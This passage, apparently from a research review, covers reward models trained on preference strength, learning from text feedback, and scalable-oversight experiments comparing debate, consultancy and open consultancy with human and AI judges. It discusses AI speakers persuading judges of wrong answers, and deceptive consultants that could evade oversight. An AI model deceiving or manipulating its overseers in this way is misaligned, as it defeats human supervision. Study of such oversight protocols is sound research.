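The margin loss requires a larger gap in reward when the preference is stronger, while the scaled loss gives the pair more weight. All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The number of bits is the most that the labels on one pair of answers can carry.

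| Reward model | Maximum bits per pair | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five aspects | 23.2 | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 4.6 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 1 | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 2.6 | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 2.6 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 7.2 | 93.7 |

Regression scored 1.5 points higher than the standard Bradley-Terry model, but only 0.3 points higher than a Bradley-Terry model that made good use of preference strength. That 0.3 is smaller than the sampling error alone, which is roughly half a point with about 3,000 test items, so there was practically no difference left between the two types. Most of the original gap arose because the standard Bradley-Terry model discarded the preference strength that annotators had provided.

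More detail did not reliably help. The margin loss used the same labels as the scaled loss, but they did not improve its results, and regression on all five aspects did slightly worse than regression on helpfulness alone. Ivison and colleagues had found the opposite with UltraFeedback, where averaged aspect scores produced better preference pairs than the overall score did. Wang and colleagues' best model used both ratings and comparisons, so its lead over models that used only one of them is partly due to the extra information.

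The team also filtered the preference data more heavily, dropping about a third of the pairs because annotators disagreed or had no clear preference. A regression model doesn't need that filter, so the two types of model may not have learned from exactly the same answers.

Preference strength made almost no difference to DPO. On AlpacaEval, DPO scored 40.4% with preference direction only, 41.1% with the margin loss and 41.0% with the scaled loss, each with a standard error of about 1.7. REINFORCE scored 57.6%, but its reward model was also trained on the ratings, and DPO was not. The ratings are unlikely to explain most of that lead, since PPO used the same reward model and scored only 43.8%.

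### Written feedback against scores

The annotators' written explanations did not improve the reward models. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a justification and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The researchers suspect that the model learns the reasons for a preference better by itself than from free-form explanations, but they note that 6,766 training pairs may be too few for a firm conclusion.

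Written feedback may be more useful when it helps the policy correct its own answers. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes one way to do this.

That paper's method trains a policy on answers together with the comments they received, so the policy learns which answers go with favourable comments. The method never converts the comments into scores.

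When judging methods that learn from text feedback, it matters whether the scalar baseline had the same text. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a strong expert model, Claude Opus 4.5, to give both detailed comments and a score. One run trains the policy, Claude Haiku 4.5, directly on the expert's scores for up to about 100,000 samples. In the text-based runs, a second copy of Haiku reads the expert's comments and supplies the rewards. The scalar run receives no comments, but it serves as a ceiling rather than a competing method. The researchers measure how much of its gain the text-based runs recover and how many expert judgments they need, so the experiment tests whether a few detailed judgments can replace many scores. A baseline that uses the comments to rewrite the prompt has closer to the same information as the text-based runs.

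Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, include scalar baselines both with and without the text. In their set-up, the policy answers a prompt $x_0$, a judge writes a critique, and the policy writes a revised answer $y_1$. In ordinary use there is no critique, so the aim is a better first answer. One of their two methods, self-distillation, makes good revisions more likely as first answers. It weights each revision by

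$$A = R(x_0,y_1) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(x_0,y_0^j),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $y_0^1,\dots,y_0^N$ are the first answers. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct and the critiques lead to eight correct revisions. Each revision then gets a weight of 0.75. If the method subtracted the average reward of the revisions instead, as GRPO normally would, every weight would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. The other method trains the policy to predict the critique itself.

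Both methods beat ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. But ordinary GRPO used only the rewards, so this lead reflects both the methods and the critiques. Multi-turn GRPO is the fairer baseline because it trains the model to revise its answers using the same critiques and rewards. It improved revised answers but improved first answers only a little, and both new methods beat it. Because this comparison has information parity, the remaining lead is due to the new methods.

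That conclusion depends on scoring first answers. Song and colleagues point out that some feedback, such as the output of running code, is also available when people use the model. On tasks with such feedback, the better revisions that multi-turn GRPO produces are a real gain that comparing only first answers would not measure.

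## Debate and consultancy when the judge cannot see the source text

In debate and consultancy, what the speakers write informs the judge, whereas written critiques inform the model in training. In early tests of these protocols, the speakers had a story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the speakers' arguments and short quotations. Debate mostly beat consultancy. However, a second speaker can help such a judge simply by revealing more of the relevant text, rather than by helping the judge to reason.

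### What the judge can learn from a transcript

Most of these tests take their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Researchers usually pick science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, which judges are unlikely to know. They keep questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that readers with unlimited time got right. The judge chooses between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters and consultants can quote the story, and a program checks each quotation against the text, so the judge can trust the quotations but can't know what the speakers left out.

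Suppose a question asks why a captain turned his ship around. An early scene suggests that he was afraid, and a later one reveals that he had secret orders. A consultant arguing that he was afraid can quote the early scene and leave out the orders. In a debate, the opponent would quote the later scene, and the judge would probably get the answer right. But the debate would have helped by supplying a fact that anyone who had read the story would know, not by improving the judge's reasoning.

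Let $A$ be the correct answer, $S$ the story, $Q$ the verified quotations and $G$ the rest of the transcript. If the speakers know nothing about the answer beyond what the story tells them, then

$$I(A;Q,G) = I(A;Q) + I(A;G\mid Q) \;\le\; I(A;S).$$

The first term is the information the judge gets from the quoted text. The second is what the arguments add, including an opponent's failure to refute a claim, which hints that the claim is true. A judge who already has the story gets no new information from the transcript, so the transcript can help only by making the story easier to use.

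Debate and consultancy have information parity here because the speakers in both can use the same story. A judge who answers alone gets no information from the story, so debate and that baseline do not have parity.

### Excerpts helped but arguments did not

The first experiments gave the judge some access to the text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers the whole story but only 90 seconds to use it. Some workers also saw excerpts that paid writers had picked to support each answer, and others saw both the excerpts and the writers' arguments. On the largest group of questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments.

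Adding rebuttals did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to rebut the opening arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain, they chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also had the opening arguments, and 72.2% when they had the rebuttals as well. None of these differences was significant.

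In these experiments, judges benefited from seeing relevant text that two opposing sides had selected, but not from the arguments about it. The judges could also skim the story themselves, which gave them less reason to rely on the speakers. Later studies therefore hid the story completely.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people as speakers and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters per round, of which 250 could be quotation. A consultant had twice those limits, so the judge could see the same amount of text per round in either protocol. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The judge's score was $\log_2 p - 0.05t$, where $p$ is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number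 of times the judge chose to continue.

The team also ran both protocols with GPT-4 as the speaker, again with human judges.

| Setting | Judge accuracy | Rounds | New quotation per round | Information per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | 0.09 bits |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | 0.01 bits |
| AI debate | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | 0.00 bits |
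| AI consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | 0.01 bits |

With human speakers, debate's ten-point lead was significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference between the protocols.

The amount of text judges saw cannot explain the human result. Consultants quoted more per round and their sessions lasted longer, so judges saw 5.8% of the story in an average consultancy and only 3.5% in an average debate. The difference was in which parts they saw. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent had an incentive to supply it. Michael and colleagues also suspect that debaters needed fewer quotations because a claim becomes more believable when an opponent cannot refute it. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

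The last column of the table is based on how far the judge's probability for the correct answer moved from start to finish. At 0.09 bits per round, a human debate conveyed about 0.24 bits in total, and a judge who starts at 50% needs one bit to reach certainty. The total can be this low despite 84% accuracy because, on a logarithmic scale, a confident mistake loses more than a confident correct answer gains. Moving from 50% to 95% on an answer gains 0.93 bits if it is right and loses 3.3 if it is wrong. In the other three settings, the average judge would have scored higher by staying at 50%.

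GPT-4's results probably reflect its skill in 2023 more than the protocols. About a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

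One weakness of the human comparison is that debates began in February 2023 but the team added consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over those months. After an adjustment for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.049, so there is some evidence for debate's lead, but it is weak.

### Stronger AI speakers

Within months, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for debate with AI speakers. The speakers were GPT-4-Turbo, which drafted 16 arguments each turn and submitted the one that a model without the story rated most persuasive. A consultant could write 300 words per turn and each debater 150, so three rounds of either protocol gave the judge at most 900 words.

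The team added two baselines. A naive judge saw only the question and the two answers, and an expert judge read the whole story.

| Judge | Naive | Consultancy | Debate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

The human expert figure comes from QuALITY's annotators, who answered a broader set of questions. It is probably too low, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. The people who judged without a transcript answered a different batch of questions from those who judged debates, so the 60% is only roughly comparable.

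With both baselines, researchers can calculate how much of the gap a protocol closes:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with the protocol} - \text{naive accuracy}}{\text{expert accuracy} - \text{naive accuracy}}.$$

With a language-model judge, debate closed about 62% of the gap to expert accuracy and consultancy closed about 13%. With human judges, debate closed 97% of the gap if true expert accuracy is 89%, but 70% if it is 100%.

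Several further results suggest that judges' accuracy depended mainly on the quotations. In both protocols, judges became less accurate when speakers could not quote the text and more accurate when speakers could only quote it, so the speakers' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. In a survey, 81% of the human judges said they relied mostly on quotations.

Rebuttals added little. Language-model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and debaters wrote their first-round arguments without seeing each other's. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause, present in 67% of cases, was poor choice of evidence by the debater with the correct answer.

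As Khan and colleagues made the speakers more persuasive, the judge's accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. The stronger debaters also used longer quotations and more verified ones, so better selection of evidence may explain part of the rise. Even if it does, developers who train speakers to persuade would want a protocol in which persuasion makes the judge more accurate.

### Nine tasks and four judges

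Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result extends beyond QuALITY. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks:

- In three tasks, the speakers had an article that the judge could not see. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which an expert's explanation of the answer served as the article.
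- In five tasks there was no article, so the judge had the same material as the speakers. They covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and GPQA in its ordinary form.
- In one task, MMMU, the questions combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the speakers in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from weakest to strongest, with the middle two about equal. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image task. Every question went through six protocols where possible: the judge alone, the judge with the article, and assigned and open versions of both consultancy and debate.

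Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues limited both consultants and debaters to 150 words per turn, so a debate contained up to twice as many words from the speakers as a consultancy. This difference in length is unlikely to explain the result, because cutting both protocols from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Debaters also chose the best of four drafts each turn, but using a single draft did not substantially lower accuracy.

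The comparison with a judge who answers alone gave a much less uniform picture.

| Judge | Debate against the judge alone, hidden article | Debate against the judge alone, no article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When the judges could not see the article, debate between two strong models helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving the judges the article worked better than debate for all four.

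Without an article, only one judge did significantly better with debate, and a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when four judges were tested. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability between judge and debaters. On the image task, debate and the judge alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues also tested weaker models as debaters. When the article was hidden from the judge, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but on tasks without an article, neither persuasiveness nor judge accuracy varied much between debaters. The researchers suggest that the judge depends more on the debaters when it has no other way to get the information.

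They regard assigned consultancy as a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The evidence for debate would be stronger if it had clearly outperformed the judge answering alone, or matched the judge with access to the article, but they found neither consistently. They still consider debate promising, partly because ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than to judge debates.

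### When the speaker picks its own side

In the open protocols, the model argues for the answer it would have given on its own. For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused their existing transcripts. They kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice, and in each debate they treated the debater arguing for the model's choice as the one who had chosen. The model's choice was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of image questions.

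Under open consultancy, the judge was about as convinced when the consultant had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly, so the judge's accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong. Compared with open consultancy, the judge in open debate did slightly worse when the speaker had chosen correctly but much better when the speaker had chosen wrongly.

These effects pull overall accuracy in opposite directions. Let $c$ be the share of correct choices. If open debate costs the judge $a$ points when the choice is right and gains $b$ points when it is wrong, overall accuracy rises only if

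$$(1-c)\,b > c\,a, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{b}{a} > \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The gain must be more than 7.3 times the loss when 88% of choices are correct, but only 2.4 times the loss when 71% are. When the judge could not see the article, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate. On the other tasks, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

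Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of the training signal, though. A judge that always agrees with a consultant that is right 88% of the time will also be right 88% of the time, but its verdicts reward wrong answers as much as right ones, so training on them would not push the consultant toward the truth. If the aim is to correct a model's mistakes, the judge's accuracy when the model chooses the wrong answer matters more, and open debate was clearly better on that measure. Neither study trained the speakers on these verdicts. Later work such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) takes up that use.

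### A ladder of baselines

Measuring what debate contributes requires comparing four conditions: the judge alone, the judge with the text, the judge hearing one speaker (consultancy), and the judge hearing two speakers (debate). The table gives the differences in accuracy between them, in percentage points, using the results from Khan and colleagues.

| Difference | What it isolates | Language-model judge | Human judges |
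|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the text, minus judge alone | How much the text is worth to this judge | 44 | At least 29 |
| One speaker, minus judge alone | Evidence from one side, less the harm from deception | 6 | 18 |
| Two speakers, minus one speaker | The opponent's evidence and criticism together | 22 | 10 |
| Two speakers, minus judge with the text | What the judge loses by relying on speakers | −17 | −1 or lower |

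Testing the judge alone also checks the questions. If the judge scores well above 50%, it may remember the story or be able to guess the answer from the wording. Here the language model judge scored at chance, so its later gains must have come from the speakers.

Human judges got most of their improvement from hearing a single consultant, while the language model judge got most of its improvement from the addition of an opposing debater. A study that reported only the difference between debate and consultancy would make debate look twice as valuable for the language model as for people, mainly because the language model gained so little from a consultant.

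Moving from consultancy to debate adds a second speaker's evidence and also lets the speakers criticize each other, so a comparison of the two formats cannot separate these effects. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates them with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither speaker responds to the other.

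| Questions | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate led ordinary consultancy by 9.0 points on both the easy and the hard questions. On the easy questions, 8.7 of those points came from the judge hearing both sides and 0.3 from the sides responding to each other. On the hard questions, the responses accounted for 3.7 points. Hearing both sides therefore explains most of the lead, although the responses may matter more as questions get harder.

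A debate contains no more information than the source text, so if judges were more accurate with the debate than with the text, the debate would have to be helping them use the evidence. If they were less accurate, the debate might still have helped them reason, but the harm from missing text outweighed that help. To measure the help directly, researchers need to give judges the text in every condition and a debate in only some.

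### Does hidden text resemble a real knowledge gap?

Researchers hide the text from the judge to imitate a future in which people supervise models that know far more than they do. Michael and colleagues argue that a judge who has never seen the story is in a similar position, and must decide whom to believe without checking everything. The judges in their human debates needed only 3.5% of the story on average, which is encouraging for questions that involve more evidence than anyone could read.

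Hiding the text also makes the experiment cleaner. Researchers know the correct answer and control the size of the information gap, and the judge can be as capable as the speakers. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge with the same information as the speakers can ignore the transcript and answer from its own knowledge. When they tried such debates, GPT-4 usually did worse judging its own debates than answering directly, and the weaker Claude 2 gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 speakers.

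Kenton and colleagues object that hiding the source text from the judge is an artificial limit, because stronger models will probably differ from people in mathematical reasoning, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, as well as in what they have read. They also doubt that supervisors will have anything like the quotation checker.

The checker gives the judge some facts that neither speaker can fake. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct. But much of what a model knows has no single source to quote. Michael and colleagues raise the related problem that knowledge built up from many examples, such as an expert's intuition, may be impossible to express in a few short passages.

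Judges also make different mistakes when they lack reasoning ability than when they lack information. When the story was hidden, debates usually failed because the judge never saw the best evidence. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-puzzle debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly even though it could see every premise. In 11, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it.

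Hidden-text results are therefore most relevant when a model has read something its supervisor has not, such as a long contract or a large collection of records, and the supervisor can verify quotations from it. They are much less relevant when the supervisor has all the evidence but cannot follow the argument.

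## Debate and consultancy when the judge sees the same material

When the judge has the same question and documents as the speakers, debate can't gain an advantage over consultancy by revealing passages the judge hasn't seen. The comparison can still be uneven, because the consultant usually has to defend a wrong answer half the time, a debate has two speakers, and the judge's instructions may suit one protocol better. Making consultants defend assigned answers and giving judges badly chosen instructions explain a good part of debate's reported lead, but not all of it.

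### How forced advocacy lowers the score

Suppose a consultant wins the judge over a share $R$ of the time when it argues for the right answer and a share $W$ of the time when it argues for the wrong one. If it has the right side a share $c$ of the time, the judge's accuracy is

$$cR + (1-c)(1-W), \qquad\text{which equals}\quad \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(R-W) \quad\text{when } c=\tfrac12.$$

If a consultant is assigned the correct and incorrect answers equally often and wins 90% of verdicts on either side, the judge's accuracy is 50%, even if the judge would have scored 80% alone. If the same consultant chose its own side and chose correctly 90% of the time, the judge would score 82%, but would still accept 90% of the incorrect answers the consultant argued for.

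Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, report enough detail to show the effect in people. Their judges rated COVID-19 claims as true or false before and after talking to one or two copies of GPT-4o. The table groups the consultancy sessions by the side the consultant had to defend.

| Protocol | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
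|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant with the right answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultant with the wrong answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |
| All consultancies | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |

The consultants moved judges a long way, but in opposite directions, so the effects cancelled out. If the consultant had been right about 70% of the time and judges had reacted in the same way, consultancy would have matched debate's 70.1%. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time, consultancy would have reached 79%. These figures are rough, because judges might well have trusted the speaker more if they had known it chose its own side.

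### Letting the consultant choose

Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that picks its own answer. In his version, developers train the consultant to be as convincing as possible, then use its pick as the final answer. If the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, a consultant rewarded for convincing the judge does best by picking the right answer, even if it would otherwise prefer to deceive.

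An open consultant can also work out the answer before committing to one, which matters when a question takes a long calculation. A speaker with an assigned side has little reason to start the calculation, because the result may support its opponent.

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected that an argument's persuasiveness depends on the protocol. A model could probably give a non-expert judge a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. The judge might accept either argument alone, but would have to choose between them in a debate. So the assumption that truth is more convincing may hold in debate but fail in consultancy.

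If arguments for wrong answers are at least as convincing as arguments for right ones, open consultancy can do worse than the assigned kind. A deceptive consultant could pick the wrong answer every time, whereas an assigned one has to defend the right answer half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about the arguments should toss a coin instead of consulting the model. But supervisors often won't know it, and assigning sides models that worst case, as Kenton and colleagues intended.

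Open consultancy is hard to improve on when the model is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people question GPT-4 about problems on which it was 75% accurate. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage, as in Kenton and colleagues' open debates.

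### Scoring the speaker instead of the judge

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) reject both kinds of consultancy as benchmarks if the measure is the judge's accuracy. They consider assigned consultancy too weak, because beating it may only show that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Open consultancy depends on how honest current models happen to be.

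On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would also score above 90% on these problems, with no oversight.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a speaker does by telling the truth:

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

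$p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a speaker argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after a speaker argues for that one. The two need not add up to one, because they come from different conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. A judge who always believes the speaker gets a difference of zero.

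The agent score difference does not depend on how often the speaker argues for the correct side. With the same two probabilities, the judge gives the truth an average probability of 60% if the speaker is assigned each side equally often, and 76% if the speaker picks the correct side nine times out of ten. The score difference is 0.29 in both cases.

However, assigned consultancy is a better benchmark than this criticism suggests. If the speaker's reward is simply its chance of winning, the advantage of telling the truth is $R-W$. By the formula above, accuracy with equally assigned sides is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(R-W)$, so accuracy and this advantage rank consultancies in the same order. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a consultant won about 21 percentage points more often when it argued for the right answer, and a debater about 40 points more often. Assigned consultancy is therefore a reasonable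 baseline for comparing how much reason each protocol gives a speaker to be truthful, though open consultancy is fairer for comparing which protocol gets the most right answers out of today's models.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Everyone saw the full question, but some of the speakers had a calculator and the judge did not. Debate had the highest agent score difference. Consultancy scored lower than setups where the judge read a single argument and could not reply, or answered alone. The number of turns made no significant difference. The team suspects that conversation makes the judge easier to manipulate. These results come from one fairly weak judge model and depend on the assumption that a model told to argue for a false answer behaves like one that wants to deceive.

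The same concern about accuracy applies to protocols in which the speakers may change their minds. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which two models start with different answers to expert-level questions, look for where they disagree, and switch sides if persuaded. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate with fixed sides. But when the speakers agree, the judge can do well by accepting their answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the speakers are generally reliable, and acknowledge that both protocols would be vulnerable to dishonest ones.

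### A critic for the consultant

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with open consultancy, so its results cannot be explained by forcing a model to argue for an assigned answer. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. In debate, a critic using the same model says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the whole problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct.

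The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the answer is a coloured grid. Tests or a known answer grid determined whether each solution was right. The team scored judges by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 42 out of 100.

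The table shows how many points debate added over open consultancy. The last column shows what the critic's opening statement added when the judge otherwise saw only the solution.

| Speakers and judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy | Gain from one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 14.0 |
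| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 2.3 |

The first three gains are significant and the last two are not. The experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three points for gpt-oss and about five for the smaller Qwen pair, so these two results do not rule out an effect from debate.

The critic helped by correcting whichever mistake the judge tended to make. With one critique, the larger Qwen judge approved 35.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong programs and slightly more of the right ones. Opus 4.5 was too strict on its own. The critique made it approve 33.3 points more of the right solutions, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

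The team found two conditions that separated the successful pairings from the others. First, the critic must classify solutions better than a judge who sees only the solution. The critic had no such advantage with gpt-oss, and it led by only 0.7 points with the smaller Qwen pair. In all five pairings, the model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough.

Second, the judge has to check what the critic says. The team reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in at least 78% of these verdicts under every protocol. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic present, the smaller Qwen judge also checked less, and both judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

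Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped and failed in the two where it didn't, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Five pairings are also a small basis for a general rule.

In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own score, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The judge's independent checking might matter more with a dishonest critic, but these critics gave their own opinions rather than defending an assigned side.

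### One critique or a full debate

In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and the small differences in score were not significant. A developer who only needs a label can therefore have the critic check the solution once and skip the rebuttals.

The critic also adds computation, so the team tested consultancy with a second consultant. On the larger Qwen pairing, this raised the score from 69.5 to 71.7, which was not a significant gain. Debate scored 83.3, about 12 points more than two consultants. On the smaller pairing, adding the second consultant significantly lowered the score, from 69.4 to 63.8, and debate had no lead over one consultant.

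This control matches some of the extra computation but does not present both sides of a question. Each consultant wrote and defended its own solution, the judge ruled on each solution separately, and nobody had to point out a flaw. The double consultancy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* can separate the effect of hearing an opposing case from the effect of hearing the speakers respond to each other, but this control cannot.

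### Half of one gain came from the prompt

The team originally instructed the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, demand a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. They removed these instructions and reran the judge on the same transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing. They also replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had played the speakers.

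| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Debate | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The simpler prompt cut debate's lead from 14.0 to 7.3 points, almost entirely by improving consultancy. The original instructions had led the smaller judge to reject too many correct programs when it had no critic to support them. Both protocols had the same information throughout, so about half of the original lead came from unequal tuning. The 7.3-point lead is the better estimate for this pairing. Nobody repeated the ARC-AGI-2 comparisons with the simpler prompt, so debate's leads of 14.0 and 15.7 points there could shrink in the same way.

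Using the larger judge reduced the lead even more. With both changes, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The critic adds little when the judge is the same model and can already assess the solution almost as well as the critic can.

A simpler prompt doesn't always help, and it lowered gpt-oss's score from 78.7 to 73.2 in debate and from 77.7 to 75.3 in consultancy. Part of the loss came from verdicts in an unreadable format, which were more common without the original instructions. For tuning parity, the experimenter therefore needs to look for a good prompt for each judge under each protocol, not just give every judge the same one. The questions used for this search should be kept out of the final test.

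Errors in the test questions can also favour one protocol. Members of the same team had earlier found that, on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, judges approved 90% of the programs marked wrong after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this mainly to faulty tests and unclear instructions. One task asked for dates from a range that included both ends. A range from 1 to 10 January should have given ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge approved them, and the benchmark counted the judge as wrong. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

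### Human judges without a hidden story

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The speakers had scientific sources to cite, so some of debate's benefit may still have come from extra evidence. Judges' final accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, but judges in the debate sessions had started 1.8 points higher. Subtracting that initial difference leaves debate about eight points ahead.

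Debate's lead over consultancy came mostly from people with mainstream views. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell by 7.5 with consultancy. Sceptics improved by 7.0 points with debate and 5.0 with consultancy. Their final accuracy was higher with debate, but not significantly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closer to giving everyone the same material. The speakers, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no sources that the judges lacked, although they presumably knew more about the topics than the judges did. The claims concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Of the study's 507 participants, 92 were in the basic debate condition and 80 in the basic consultancy condition, while the rest took part in group discussions or other variations.

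Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement. Accuracy with consultancy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, but people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group's accuracy started ten points lower than the consultancy group's, which makes the size of debate's advantage hard to judge. The debate group improved by 18.8 points more but finished only 8.9 points higher. A group that starts at 41% on questions with two possible answers could move up towards 50% just by guessing again. Most of the starting gap came from people with mistaken general beliefs about the topic, who were right about the specific claim 20.0% of the time before debate and 37.5% before consultancy.

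One way to deal with this is to analyze people who started with the right answer separately from those who started with the wrong one. The COVID-19 study's figures cover judges with mainstream views.

| Study and protocol | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, debate | 89% | 35% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 56% | 41% |
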